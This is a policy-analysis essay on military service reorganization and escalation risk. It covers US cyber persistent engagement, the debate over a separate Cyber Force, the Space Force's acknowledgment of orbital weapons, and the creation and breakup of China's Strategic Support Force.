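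In later work, Fischerkeller and Harknett argue that states usually avoid cyber operations that do as much harm as an armed attack, but compete freely below that level. They call this tacit arrangement "agreed competition." Each side learns what the other will tolerate by acting and watching the response. On this view, continuous contact makes escalation less likely because it gives both sides practice in recognizing the limits.

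### Data, surveys and war games

States have mostly shown restraint in cyber conflict. Brandon Valeriano and Ryan Maness (2014) examined 126 pairs of rival states between 2001 and 2011 and found that only 20 had used cyber operations against each other. Most of those operations were limited. Nadiya Kostyuk and Yuri Zhukov, in *Invisible Digital Front* (2019), compared 1,841 cyberattacks with 26,289 physical military operations in Ukraine from 2014 to 2016. If cyberattacks provoked violence or helped one side fight, the number of physical attacks should have changed after them. They found no clear effect. But the war had already begun, and many of the cyberattacks were minor, so the result doesn't show what a serious attack would do between two countries at peace.

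Survey experiments help separate how the public reacts to the means of an attack from how it reacts to the damage. Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider (2019) gave Americans scenarios in which cyber, conventional or nuclear attacks had comparable effects. People were less willing to retaliate with force against the cyberattacks. Ryan Shandler and colleagues showed people in the United States, Britain and Israel simulated news reports of terrorism, and found that cyberattacks produced strong support for retaliation only when they killed someone. The public may therefore tolerate cyberattacks because they have rarely killed anyone so far.

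War games come closer to the decisions leaders would face. Schneider's 2017 review of games held at the US Naval War College found that players hesitated to use cyberattacks before a conventional war began, and seldom responded to cyberattacks with bombs or missiles. She and two colleagues later ran a game with 580 players, described in *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (2023). Each team played a government in a crisis with a nuclear-armed rival. Some teams had a cyber weapon that could disrupt the rival's nuclear command system, some learned that their own system was vulnerable, and for others both or neither was true.

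Fear of being hacked did not lead players to use nuclear weapons first. More worrying, teams with a cyber weapon tended to trust it too much and fought more aggressive campaigns against the rival's nuclear forces. Teams vulnerable to hacking were more inclined to let subordinates or automatic systems launch weapons, which raises the risk of an accident. This suggests that cyber operations are most dangerous when they affect nuclear forces, and that the number of ordinary intrusions is a poor measure of that danger.

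Cyber operations can also take the place of violence in real events. After Iran shot down an American drone in June 2019, President Trump called off an air strike. According to press reports, Cyber Command attacked a computer system that Iranian forces had used to plan attacks on oil tankers. Iran did not respond with a larger attack on American forces that month. In *Escalation Dynamics in Cyberspace* (2023), Erica Lonergan and Shawn Lonergan give reasons to expect such outcomes: cyber operations take a long time to prepare, their effects are uncertain and often temporary, and secrecy lets both governments avoid a public confrontation.

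### Tacit limits or misread intrusions

This evidence is consistent with agreed competition, but it does not show that persistent engagement caused the restraint. Valeriano and Maness's data end in 2011 and Kostyuk and Zhukov's in 2016, so the restraint they recorded came before the United States adopted the doctrine.

Critics worry most that the victim of an intrusion can't tell whether its purpose is defensive. Ben Buchanan applied the security dilemma to networks in *The Cybersecurity Dilemma* (2017). A state has to enter its rivals' networks well in advance whether it wants warning of attacks or the ability to attack later, and the victim finds the same hidden access in both cases. In February 2024, American agencies announced that Chinese hackers had kept access to some US infrastructure for at least five years, and judged that the hackers were preparing to disrupt it in a crisis. Chinese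 officials who found Cyber Command inside their own power or transport networks would have just as much reason to assume it was preparing an attack, even if its purpose was defensive.

Jason Healey, a former White House cyber official, made a related objection in 2019. Persistent engagement assumes that pressure will eventually persuade rivals to do less. He warned that they might instead work harder or take larger risks, and that American officials could mistake this for proof that they needed to apply more pressure. Healey and the political scientist Robert Jervis later argued that cyber operations can release tension in calm periods but add to it in an acute crisis, when leaders have little time and already expect an attack.

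The two views differ mainly on how well governments can interpret each other's intrusions. Tacit limits require each side to notice an operation, identify who is responsible and understand why it stopped where it did. Secrecy makes all of that difficult, and a state cannot learn limits from operations it does not detect. In December 2020 a private company discovered that Russian spies had entered at least nine US federal agencies through software updates from SolarWinds, a Texas company. Cyber Command had been practicing persistent engagement for two years and had not stopped them. The Russian operation was espionage, which most states tolerate, so it arguably stayed within the limits, but it shows that a government can miss a major intrusion for months.

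### The case for a Cyber Force

The campaign for a separate service is mostly about personnel rather than escalation. A Cyber Force would recruit and train specialists, while Cyber Command would continue to direct operations.

Supporters of a Cyber Force argue that the services have treated cyber work as a secondary task. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank, interviewed more than 75 current and retired officers for a 2024 report that called the existing system broken. The Navy, for example, did not create its maritime cyber warfare officer specialty until 2023. Paul Nakasone, who led Cyber Command from 2018 to 2024, opposes a new service. But he said he could not get the existing services to train people consistently to the standard he needed, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Former CYBERCOM Commanders Urge Caution on Push for New Military Cyber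 Service*. People doing the same job on neighboring teams may also have different pay, career paths and chances of promotion.

FDD's *Building the Future U.S. Cyber Force* (2025) called the status quo unsustainable and described how a new service might work. Federal News Network's *Here is what a separate cyber force could look like* (2025) notes that the plan also specified what the service would not do, which matters because every part of the military uses computers.

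The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), another think tank, worked with FDD on a more detailed plan. On June 3, 2026, their commission recommended a force of 20,000 active-duty members, up to 5,000 National Guard members and 6,000 civilians. All the uniformed members would be commissioned officers or warrant officers, who are technical specialists. KSL's *A new service branch could be joining the US Armed Forces family* reports that the force would cost $10 billion to $11 billion to set up and would begin initial operations 12 to 18 months after work starts.

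The commission did not decide whether to place the new service in the Department of the Army, much as the Marine Corps is part of the Department of the Navy, or to give it its own civilian department. The table compares these two options with Cyber Command's current reform program, CYBERCOM 2.0.

| | CYBERCOM 2.0 | Cyber Force in the Army Department | Cyber Force with its own department |
|---|---|---|---|
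| Recruitment and promotion | Existing services | Cyber Force | Cyber Force |
| Advanced training | Cyber Command | Cyber Force | Cyber Force |
| Operations | Cyber Command | Cyber Command | Cyber Command |
| Main attraction | Quickest and cheapest | Uses an existing bureaucracy | Gives cyber the highest priority |
| Main drawback | Services still control careers | The much larger Army may neglect it | Takes much longer to establish |

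Placing a Cyber Force inside the Army Department would be easier, but it could recreate some of the neglect that the new service is supposed to end. The force would still control its own promotions, a power that Cyber Command lacks and that is decisive in Rosen's theory.

### Objections and the alternative

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth approved the plan to carry out CYBERCOM 2.0 in November 2025. It moves all advanced training to Cyber Command and gives the command more influence over staffing and equipment, on the model of Special Operations Command. Timothy Haugh, Nakasone's successor, argued that these changes would produce results sooner than a new service, and that a future service would need the same reforms anyway. Nakasone told the National Academies, an independent research body that Congress had asked to study the question, that "service bureaucracy is one of the great killers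 of ingenuity and agility."

Supporters answer that Congress has tried this approach for years. Joshua Stiefel, a former congressional staff member who co-chaired the CSIS commission, told reporters that lawmakers could not give Cyber Command much more authority without taking it from the service chiefs (Nextgov, *Push for new Cyber Force service branch narrowly fails in the Senate*, 2026). He also pointed out that land, sea, air and space each have a dedicated service, and that opponents of the Air Force and Space Force once made similar arguments. But the US Navy kept its aircraft between the world wars and built better carrier forces than Britain, which had moved its naval airmen into a separate service. Cyber specialists who work closely with ships or infantry units may resemble naval airmen more than they resemble bomber crews.

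It would be hard to decide which work belongs to the new service. Haugh noted that the Space Force can claim everything above a certain altitude, but no such line separates cyber work from the rest of the military. By his count, the Defense Department has 225,000 cyber personnel, broadly defined, and 15,000 networks. A Cyber Force responsible for protecting all those networks might have little time to prepare for combat. If it left that job to the other services, each would still need thousands of cyber specialists and would compete with the Cyber Force to recruit them.

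Cost is uncertain too. The Congressional Research Service cites estimates of up to $20 billion a year to run a cyber service, compared with a request of $7.7 billion for all military cyberspace operations in fiscal year 2027. The two figures may cover different activities, but the start-up cost would probably be a small part of the total. A former senior Cyber Command official also told Air & Space Forces Magazine that a reorganization would not by itself keep skilled people from leaving. That seems right about pay, but it is less persuasive about promotion, which a separate service would control.

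Research on how organizations split offers another way to judge the proposal. Bruno Dyck and Frederick Starke (1999) studied groups that left church congregations to form new ones. In their model, some members of a fairly harmonious organization develop a new idea and press for change. Others resist, the conflict intensifies, and the dissenters eventually leave. A study from NDU Press, the National Defense University's publisher, applies the model to military cyber forces.

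The public debate only partly fits this pattern. The services have resisted change and frustration has grown, but cyber officers cannot leave and found their own service, because only Congress can create one. The campaign's most visible leaders are legislators, retired officers and think-tank researchers, while two former heads of Cyber Command have urged delay. The airmen who campaigned for an independent Air Force had stronger support from their own commanders. At least one of the five conditions Hyland identified for the Air Force's independence, the support of the parent services, is missing here. The Stimson Center's *Three Questions We Should Ask About an Independent US Cyber Force* also found little public evidence in 2025 that the White House was about to call for a new service.

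### The Cyber Force in the 2027 defense bill

In June 2026 Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, a New York Democrat, proposed an amendment to the Senate's version of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) for fiscal year 2027 that would have created a Cyber Force under the Army. The Senate Armed Services Committee rejected it by 14 votes to 13, with four Republicans and nine Democrats in favor. Opponents mainly argued that Congress should wait for the National Academies' study, according to The Record's *Cyber Force not included in Senate defense policy roadmap*. Senator Mike Rounds, who chairs the cyber subcommittee, added that AI was changing how the military handles cybersecurity.

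The committee chose smaller changes. Its bill orders an independent review of whether Cyber Command has the organization and resources it needs. It would also create an under secretary of defense for cyber, information and networks, to end a dispute between two Pentagon offices over who controls what. The Senate Armed Services Committee separately included permission for a robotics command. In the House, Representative Andy Ogles of Tennessee proposed a "United States Cyber Force Act." *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (Ogles, 2026) describes a uniformed service that would protect critical infrastructure at home, a broader job than preparing teams for Cyber Command.

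Disputes unrelated to cyber then held up the whole defense bill. On July 14 the Senate failed to begin debate, in a vote of 50 to 46. MeriTalk attributes this to Democratic objections over military action in Iran and the bill's cost. The House passed its version on July 22 by 216 votes to 212 (Lee, 2026, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*). On December 3 the Senate majority leader, John Thune, took a step toward combining the NDAA with a bill to keep the government open after December 11. Thune thought negotiators had agreed on enough of the NDAA for it to pass, and that the text might appear that weekend (Rosenberg and Rainey, 2026, *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military*). The Cyber Force was therefore still a proposal in early December 2026, and the Senate committee's narrow rejection was the clearest sign of its prospects in that year's bill.

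## The US Space Force and weapons in orbit

President Trump signed the law creating the Space Force on December 20, 2019, making it the first new American military service since the Air Force in 1947. China, Russia and the United States had all tested ways of attacking satellites long before that, so the Space Force seems to have joined a competition already under way. But it gave space weapons their own budget and a chief on the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and in September 2026 its leaders acknowledged for the first time that the United States had weapons in orbit.

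### Why the Space Commission stopped short

In January 2001 a commission created by Congress and led by Donald Rumsfeld, a former defense secretary, warned that the United States risked a "Space Pearl Harbor," a surprise attack on its satellites. The commissioners thought the Air Force treated space mainly as a way to help aircraft. But they rejected a separate department for space because the field did not yet have enough qualified people, money or distinct missions to sustain one. They preferred to strengthen the Air Force's space organization, and suggested that a Space Corps inside the Department of the Air Force might make sense in five to ten years.

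Rumsfeld became defense secretary again that month and carried out several of the recommendations, but the September 11 attacks soon changed the Pentagon's priorities. In October 2002 the Pentagon closed US Space Command, a joint headquarters created in 1985, and gave its work to Strategic Command.

### How Congress overcame the Air Force

The idea returned after China destroyed one of its own weather satellites with a missile on January 11, 2007. In Aviation Week's *How The U.S. Space Force Aims To Avoid A Second Sputnik Moment*, General Stephen Whiting, who now leads Space Command, says the test ended a "deceiving" calm. By 2016, government auditors had counted about 60 organizations with some role in managing military space programs.

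In 2017 two members of the House of Representatives, Republican Mike Rogers and Democrat Jim Cooper, proposed a Space Corps within the Department of the Air Force. Rogers complained that none of the 37 colonels the Air Force had just chosen for promotion to general was a career space officer. By Rosen's promotion test, that was the most serious complaint. Air Force Secretary Heather Wilson answered that a new corps would add cost and bureaucracy. Defense Secretary James Mattis also objected, and Congress dropped the plan.

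Trump revived it in 2018 by ordering a service "separate but equal" to the Air Force. Wilson then estimated that a new department would cost about $13 billion over five years. The administration cut the cost to less than $2 billion by keeping the service inside the Department of the Air Force. Democrats in Congress accepted the Space Force in exchange for paid parental leave for federal employees.

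Posen's theory explains much of this, since civilians forced the change on reluctant officers as foreign threats grew. It explains the timing less well, because the result depended on one president's enthusiasm and a trade over an unrelated benefit. The case also suggests that not all of Hyland's five conditions are necessary. The president backed the Space Force, but the parent service had resisted it, and the government was not reorganizing its whole defense establishment.

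### Two organizations for one mission

The Pentagon had reopened US Space Command on August 29, 2019, less than four months before the Space Force began. General John Raymond led both for eight months, until August 2020. Under the usual American division of labor, the Space Force supplies forces and Space Command uses them.

Critics thought two new headquarters were too many for such a small mission, because they would compete for the same scarce experts and both would have reason to ask for more space weapons. In August 2026 Whiting said that his command needed "credible, acknowledged, kinetic and non-kinetic fires," as Breaking Defense (2026) reported. Kinetic weapons physically strike or destroy a satellite, while non-kinetic ones, such as jammers and cyberattacks, interfere with it. The Space Force already wanted to build such weapons, and now Whiting's command was requesting them.

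Today one general buys space weapons and another would use them. This is an advantage over Strategic Air Command, which trained the bomber crews, commanded them and dominated the planning of their targets. But the division is a weak check when both generals come from the same small service, as Whiting and the current head of the Space Force do.

### From supporting other forces to controlling space

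Military satellites had mostly helped forces on Earth by taking photographs, relaying messages, guiding weapons and detecting missile launches. *Spacepower*, the Space Force's first doctrine, published in 2020, kept that work and added the responsibilities of preserving American freedom of action in space and providing "independent options." The latter meant that space forces should be able to achieve strategic results by themselves.

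That is close to what we would expect from the first route from organization to risk, since a new service needs something decisive to do on its own. But as with bombing, the interest in offense came before the service was independent. The Air Force published doctrine for attacking enemy space systems in 2004, when it still owned nearly all the people and equipment involved.

General Chance Saltzman, who led the Space Force from 2022 to 2026, at first put more weight on restraint. His 2023 theory of "competitive endurance" called for avoiding surprise, denying an enemy any benefit from attacking first, and fighting without filling orbits with debris. If Van Evera's reasoning is right, removing the benefit of attacking first would make crises safer.

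In 2025 the service published a warfighting framework and a new basic doctrine that put control of space at the center. The framework covers attacks on satellites, their radio links, and ground stations. The Arms Control Association's *Pentagon Acknowledges Space Weapons* (2026) notes that the doctrine's definition of space control leaves out satellite support for other military operations. Saltzman said in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New SECAF Nominee Endorses ‘Space Control’ and Counter-Space Weapons* that using force to control space takes a "purpose-built organization," and "in other words, it requires a Space Force."

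Practice has changed less than doctrine. Space Force electronic warfare units supported the American B-2 bombers that attacked Iran in June 2025, according to DVIDS, a Pentagon news service. Civilians also encouraged the change. *Meink Reveals Space Force Has On-Orbit Space Control Weapons* (Albon, 2026) cites a December 2025 executive order in which Trump emphasized the service's role in attack as well as defense.

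### The September 2026 disclosure

On September 14, 2026, Air Force Secretary Troy Meink, the civilian who oversees both the Air Force and the Space Force, announced that the United States had "on-orbit space control weapons capable of defending the joint force." He refused to elaborate, and *Meink: U.S. Has Orbiting Space Control Weapons* (Smith, 2026) quotes him as calling the phrase "very well thought out." The next day General Douglas Schiess, who had taken over the Space Force less than two weeks earlier, said his service operated the weapons.

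Nobody has said publicly what they are. Victoria Samson of the Secure World Foundation, which studies space security, suggested to Smith that they might be jammers, which create no debris. Even so, she thought the announcement was a first, because officials had never before acknowledged putting a satellite designed as a weapon in space. The 1967 Outer Space Treaty bans nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction from orbit, but not conventional weapons.

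Schiess described the weapons as a defense against "space-enabled attacks," which could mean more than protecting American satellites. The Arms Control Association points out that they might also disable foreign satellites that help an enemy on the ground. It cites a CNN report that Russia gave Iran satellite intelligence before a March 27, 2026, missile attack that wounded 12 Americans at a base in Saudi Arabia. If the United States had disabled a Russian satellite to prevent that attack, it would have used force against a nuclear power that was not openly fighting in the war.

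Officials presented the disclosure as a response to rivals. Schiess said "it was time" because of Russian and Chinese advances (Novelly, 2026, *‘It was time’ to admit US has weapons in orbit*). The deterrence argument for disclosure is that a secret weapon cannot discourage an enemy who doesn't know about it. *Space Superiority and the Military Tools to Secure It* (Bingen, 2026) also argues that space control weapons can strengthen deterrence if commanders build them into joint operations.

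Samson feared it would backfire, since China and Russia could cite it to justify their own weapons, and the United States depends on satellites more than they do. Experts also expected China and Russia to respond by acting more openly (Novelly, 2026, *US military has ‘on-orbit’ space weapons, Air Force Secretary reveals*). Within days, General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, said the Pentagon must prepare for battles around the moon, according to Defense One.

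### Money and people

The Space Force started with about 16,000 military and civilian staff, though at first they still belonged to the Air Force. The table gives the number of uniformed members Congress authorized each year and the approximate budget. The service had only a small start-up fund in fiscal year 2020.

| Fiscal year | Authorized uniformed members | Budget, billions of dollars |
|---|---|---|
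| 2021 | 6,434 | 15 |
| 2022 | 8,400 | 18 |
| 2023 | 8,600 | 26 |
| 2024 | 9,400 | 29 |
| 2025 | 9,800 | 29 |
| 2026 | 10,400 | More than 40 |

Some of this growth came from moving existing work into the Space Force. It took over Army and Navy communications satellites, and in October 2022 it absorbed the Space Development Agency, which buys large groups of small satellites. The 2026 figure includes money from a one-time spending law, but Barnes argues in *U.S. Space Force* (2026) that rapid growth must continue for several more years.

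By September 2026, the Space Force was seeking a much larger budget. *Space Force Chief Admits the US Is Actively Utilizing Orbital Weapons* (Wilkins, 2026) refers to a "$71 billion budget hike," but $71 billion is probably the whole request, since an increase of that size would nearly triple the budget.

Space Force leaders have tied these requests to the threat. At his confirmation hearing in July 2026, Schiess told senators that China justified the budget (Novelly, 2026, *China justifies Space Force's budget, nominee tells lawmakers in smooth confirmation hearing*). In the speech that revealed the weapons, Meink said that the threat was changing faster than he had thought possible and complained about the slow budget process (U.S. Space Force, 2026, *SecAF announces on-orbit space control weapons*). This is an example of the second route, though it would be a danger only if estimates of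 the threat were too high. Unlike Soviet missiles in 1960, many Chinese and Russian tests are visible to foreign governments and private trackers.

### Who moved first

The table lists some of the main tests, deployments and reorganizations. Inspection satellites, which can approach other satellites to photograph or repair them, can usually also interfere with them.

| Period | China | Soviet Union and Russia | United States |
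|---|---|---|---|
| 1960s to 1980s | No known tests | Tested a satellite that exploded near its target, 1968–1982 | Kept nuclear-armed Thor missiles for use against satellites, 1964–1975; destroyed a satellite with a missile from a fighter, 1985 |
| 2004 to 2018 | Destroyed a satellite, 2007; tested a rocket that could reach much higher orbits, 2013; put its space units in a new force, 2015 | Flew inspection satellites and tested a new ground-launched missile, from about 2014; merged its air and space forces, 2015 | Fielded a satellite jammer, 2004; destroyed a failing satellite, 2008; launched inspection satellites, 2014 |
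| 2019 | | Launched a satellite that later followed an American spy satellite | Reopened Space Command; created the Space Force |
| 2020 to 2023 | Towed a dead satellite into a higher orbit, 2022 | Fired an object from a satellite, 2020; destroyed a satellite, 2021 | Fielded an improved jammer, 2020; pledged to stop destructive missile tests, 2022 |
| 2024 to 2026 | Split up its 2015 force, 2024; practiced close maneuvers that a US general called "dogfighting," by 2025 | Faced US allegations that it was developing a nuclear weapon for space, 2024 | Began developing missile interceptors for orbit; acknowledged weapons in orbit, 2026 |

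This sequence shows that the Space Force did not start the competition. China and Russia both reorganized their space forces four years before it was created, and the Air Force started the American programs for jammers and inspection satellites. The idea of displaying weapons to deter rivals is also older than the service. SOFREP's *Air Force secretary says US may demonstrate space weapons to deter opponents* reports that Wilson suggested it while she was Air Force secretary, though the article wrongly describes all weapons in orbit as treaty violations.

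Some later Russian behavior also has other explanations. Pentagon officials told Air & Space Forces Magazine that Russia was developing its nuclear anti-satellite weapon because its conventional forces were weaker than NATO's, and American officials said Russia had been working on the idea for years. Meink said that "we didn't start the race to weaponize space" (Machi 2025, *USAF Secretary*).

The argument that the Space Force sharpened the competition is about the competition's pace. The Air Force had to weigh satellites against fighters and bombers, but Space Force leaders can make their own case to Congress. They have a professional interest in treating space as a place to fight, and their public language may convince foreign planners that the United States intends to fight there. In February 2026, when The Washington Times (2026) asked Saltzman about the goal of dominating space, he said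 that the Space Force "was created to do just that." The service was then deploying three electronic jammers.

Neither side can settle the question yet. A military satellite can take five to ten years to develop, so Chinese or Russian programs that began as a response to the Space Force may only now be appearing. The Pentagon also has not disclosed when work on its orbital weapons began. If the Air Force started that work before 2019, the weapons are weak evidence that the Space Force's independence made the United States more aggressive.

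The United States has also shown some restraint. In April 2022, after debris from Russia's test endangered the International Space Station, it promised not to conduct any more tests that destroy satellites with missiles launched from Earth. That December, China and Russia voted against a UN resolution calling on every country to make the same promise. Civilian leaders made the American pledge, but the Space Force had its own reason to support it, because debris threatens the satellites it operates. The pledge does not cover jammers or weapons based in orbit.

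Missile defense may now matter more than the Space Force's own doctrine. Golden Dome, Trump's planned national missile defense, includes interceptors in orbit that the Space Force intends to demonstrate in 2028, according to The Washington Times. The Foreign Policy Research Institute (FPRI, 2025) points out that missile defenses can also shoot down satellites. China and Russia therefore have reason to count the interceptors as anti-satellite weapons, whatever the United States intends.

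### How an attack on satellites could look like the start of a nuclear war

American warning satellites detect the heat of a missile's exhaust, usually within about a minute of launch. An intercontinental missile takes roughly 30 minutes to arrive, and ground radars may not detect it until about half that time has passed. Without the satellites, a president would have much less time to decide how to respond and no second source to confirm the radar data.

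The same satellites also detect shorter-range missiles with conventional warheads and help defenses intercept them. James Acton, a nuclear policy scholar at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, calls this mixing of nuclear and conventional roles "entanglement." In a war over Taiwan, for example, China might blind a warning satellite to help its conventional missiles hit American air bases. But a country planning a nuclear first strike would also want to blind that satellite, so officials in Washington could not safely assume that China's aim was limited. They might put bombers on alert and send more submarines to sea, and Chinese leaders could then mistake those precautions for preparations to attack. The 2018 US nuclear policy review listed attacks on warning systems among the non-nuclear attacks that might lead to a nuclear response.

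This would be inadvertent escalation. Jamming or a technical failure could cause the same alarm without leaving debris to show what had happened. Strategic Air Command faced a similar problem with its radar at Thule, so it kept a bomber nearby. No country is known to have attacked another's warning satellites, so the argument for this danger rests on reasoning about how governments would behave.

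Russia and China face the same danger, and because they have fewer warning satellites than the United States, losing one would matter more to them. The 2026 announcement may have increased the danger, because it revealed that the United States has weapons in orbit but didn't identify them. A Russian officer who sees an unfamiliar American satellite approach a Russian warning satellite has to consider that the American one might be armed. Governments could reduce that risk by agreeing to keep their satellites a minimum distance from one another's warning satellites, and an outside observer could check whether they did so.

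The Space Force is also buying many small tracking satellites in low orbits, which an enemy could not easily destroy all at once. Like Polaris submarines, they reduce the reward for attacking first. But they will also guide missile defenses, which gives an enemy in a conventional war another reason to attack them. Whiting's priorities for 2029 to 2033 include ways to counter other countries' large constellations.

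## China's Strategic Support Force, created in 2015 and dissolved in 2024

At the end of 2015, China merged most of its military space, cyber, electronic warfare and psychological units into the Strategic Support Force. On April 19, 2024, it dissolved the force and divided the units among three smaller organizations. The People's Liberation Army (PLA), which includes all of China's armed services, gave no public reason for the change. *A New Step in China's Military Reform* (Wuthnow, 2025) notes that President Xi Jinping had never before reversed one of his own military reforms.

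### What the force combined

Before 2015, four headquarters called general departments ran much of the PLA, and three of them had units that later joined the Strategic Support Force. One branch of the General Staff Department spied on foreign networks, and another attacked them. The table shows which organization handled each kind of work before and after each reorganization.

| Work | Owner before the 2015 reform | Place in the Strategic Support Force | Owner since April 2024 |
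|---|---|---|---|
| Space launch, satellites, space surveillance | Mainly the General Armament Department | Space Systems Department | Aerospace Force |
| Cyber espionage, electronic intelligence | General Staff Department, Third Department | Network Systems Department | Cyberspace Force |
| Cyberattack, electronic warfare | General Staff Department, Fourth Department | Network Systems Department | Cyberspace Force |
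| Psychological operations against Taiwan | General Political Department | Network Systems Department | Probably the Cyberspace Force |
| Military communications networks | General Staff Department, Informatization Department | Separate base, added between 2017 and 2019 | Information Support Force |

*A Disturbance in the Force* (Dahm, 2024) estimates that the force had 200,000 to 250,000 people, or 10 to 12 percent of the PLA. That made it almost as large as Japan's military and more than twenty times the size of today's US Space Force.

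The planners moved whole units into the new force instead of building new ones, an approach that Costello and McReynolds (2018), in *China's Strategic Support Force*, call "bricks, not clay." The units kept their addresses, phone numbers and key staff, so Costello and McReynolds could trace many of them through hundreds of contracts and tender notices, and through the code numbers that the PLA uses to disguise its units. Because the units moved whole, the merger at first changed whom they answered to more than how they worked.

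Under Xi's wider reform, the services would prepare forces and five regional headquarters called theater commands would use them, much as in the American system. The Strategic Support Force did not fit this scheme because it both trained its own people and directed their operations, as Strategic Air Command had done in the United States.

### The theory of information dominance

Chinese strategists concluded from the American victory over Iraq in 1991 that information technology had given the United States an overwhelming advantage, but had also made its forces dependent on satellites and networks that a weaker enemy could attack. They then developed the goal of information dominance, which means keeping one's own sensors and communications working while disrupting the enemy's. Chinese doctrine treats this as a condition for winning the rest of the war.

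Major General Ye Zheng, an influential PLA theorist, argued in lectures published in 2013 that information warfare favors the attacker, according to Costello and McReynolds. Hidden access to an enemy network is most useful at the start of a war and loses much of its value once used. A military must therefore gain that access in peacetime, which blurs the line between spying and preparing to attack.

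The theory gave China a good reason to put its network spies and network attackers under one commander, as the United States had done with the National Security Agency and Cyber Command. The reason for adding space was more abstract, that Chinese theorists saw satellites and computer networks as extensions of each other because both carry information and depend on the electromagnetic spectrum. Chinese writers had called for a space force as early as 2007 and for a cyber command after the United States created one, but Costello and McReynolds found no clear Chinese precedent for combining the two. They think the PLA took the idea from US Strategic Command, which was then responsible for both.

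If Van Evera's reasoning is right, a doctrine that rewards early attack makes a crisis more dangerous. Costello and McReynolds read Chinese texts as reserving combined cyber and missile strikes for a war that leaders consider inevitable, but leaders can be wrong about that. The preference for early attack predates the Strategic Support Force, since Ye's lectures came out two years before the force existed, and it has outlasted the force. In its latest China report, *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (2025), the Department of War still expects China to attack American command and supply networks at the start of a conflict. Like the American airmen's doctrine before 1947, China's seems to have come more from the technology and the expected enemy than from the organization.

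### Three forces in place of one

The three successors report directly to the Central Military Commission, the Communist Party body that commands the armed forces and that Xi chairs. Officially, they and a logistics force are the military's four "arms," which rank below its four services: the army, the navy, the air force and the Rocket Force, which operates most of China's land-based missiles.

The Aerospace Force supports most of China's satellites, tracks foreign ones and helps warn of missile attacks. The Cyberspace Force conducts cyber operations, electronic warfare and psychological operations. The Information Support Force runs the PLA's communications networks and probably defends them. China had not previously assigned this work to an organization of such high rank, and Wuthnow expects the higher rank to help the force's commander secure funding and get the services' incompatible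 equipment to work together.

The Strategic Support Force had the same rank as the theater commands, and the forces that replaced it rank one step lower. Wuthnow thinks this will make it easier for a theater commander to borrow their units. But the commander of the Eastern Theater, who would direct a war over Taiwan, still controls no space or cyber forces in peacetime. If crises broke out in two places, the Central Military Commission would have to decide which commander got them.

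### Why China undid the merger

The best-supported explanation is that the merger never integrated its parts. The PLA gives organizations grades much as it gives officers ranks, and an organization has difficulty directing another of equal grade. The staff department meant to run the force's operations had the same grade as the space and network departments it was supposed to direct. John Costello and Joe McReynolds point out in the Jamestown Foundation's *Planned Obsolescence* (2024) that the force also seems never to have created units at the level where space and cyber specialists would have worked together. When the PLA reorganized the force between 2017 and 2019, it did not fix these problems, and it added communications as a third, largely separate branch. According to Wuthnow, personnel kept their existing jobs and locations.

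Costello and McReynolds suggest that this may have been intentional. They think the force was probably an "incubator" where scattered space and cyber units could grow until they were ready to stand alone, and that it also helped Xi reduce the army's influence. Wuthnow replies that the PLA had never created a major headquarters as a temporary measure, and that Xi spoke at its founding as if he expected it to last. China also set up its logistics force in 2016 without an incubator. Costello and McReynolds had written in 2018 that the force existed mainly to combine different kinds of information warfare, so the incubator theory looks like a reinterpretation after the event. But it does explain why the PLA spent the middle years strengthening the separate branches.

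A related explanation is that the headquarters had become an unnecessary layer of command. If it did not coordinate its branches, it mainly slowed orders and information. A 2022 Chinese article quoted by Wuthnow said that a military with too many layers responds slowly and resists change, and recommended assigning space and network units to lower-level commanders. People in China were therefore discussing the problem two years before the breakup, though the article did not propose abolishing the force.

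The evidence for corruption is weaker. The force's last commander, General Ju Qiansheng, disappeared from public view in the summer of 2023, and Xi dismissed Defense Minister Li Shangfu, a former deputy commander of the force, that October. Wuthnow says that Li's offenses concerned a later job in weapons purchasing, and that Ju reappeared without facing charges. But the Pentagon's report mentions Ju alongside officers under investigation whose cases the party had not publicly settled. Even if Ju was corrupt, that would not explain why Xi abolished the whole organization, because after a worse scandal in the Rocket Force, Xi replaced its leaders and kept the force.

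The last explanation is that Xi wanted more direct control. C4ISRNET's *Why China axed the Strategic Support Force and reshuffled the military* (2024) notes that the commission's leaders can now deal with each force without going through another headquarters. Costello and McReynolds also point to the Chinese spy balloon that the United States shot down in February 2023, which embarrassed Xi. Wuthnow thinks it reasonable to suppose that the force's leaders had not kept Xi informed about the balloon program, but nobody has published evidence of this.

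The old force was already under party control through the Central Military Commission, so dissolving it only removed one headquarters from the chain of command. The change may not improve Xi's oversight. Wuthnow observes that Xi can spend only part of his time on military affairs, that the commission has few members with technical expertise, and that it now has three organizations to supervise instead of one. Between October 2023 and March 2025, Xi also removed one of the commission's members and suspended another, and the authorities reportedly detained a third.

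### The mergers that lasted

When China dissolved the force in 2024, it split it along the lines between its branches and left most of the smaller mergers inside them intact. Takshashila Institution's *New Frontiers in China's Military Organisation* (2025) is therefore too broad in calling the combination of space, cyber and information "a failed experiment." Network spies and network attackers, whom the PLA had kept apart before 2015, now both belong to the Cyberspace Force. Their work overlaps, and they get in each other's way when nobody coordinates them. Satellite operators and hackers shared a theory but had different equipment, training and daily work. The case suggests that grouping technologies works better when their users share tasks than when planners merely put the technologies in the same category.

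This conclusion is tentative, because a merger can survive without working well. Network defense and network attack now belong to different forces, which may also create new difficulties because defenders learn from attackers.

CSIS's *Force Design for the Twenty-First Century Fight* (2025) applies the case to the proposed US Cyber Force. It argues that a separate force does not automatically improve integration, and that the United States should be willing to revise an organization that falls short of expectations. Revision would be harder in the United States because only Congress could abolish a service, whereas Xi dissolved a force of about 200,000 people at a single ceremony. Revision can be disruptive even in China. In December 2025, twenty months after the breakup, the Pentagon judged that the PLA's cyber and similar forces were probably still dealing with organizational problems.

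Foreign researchers have little direct evidence about any of this. The breakup surprised most of them, although Dahm notes that the Pentagon had used the names Aerospace Force and Cyberspace Force in its 2023 report. One passage in the 2025 report lists technical reconnaissance under the Cyberspace Force, while another lists technical intelligence collection under the Information Support Force. The second passage closely matches Costello and McReynolds's 2018 description of the whole Strategic Support Force, so it may be out of date.

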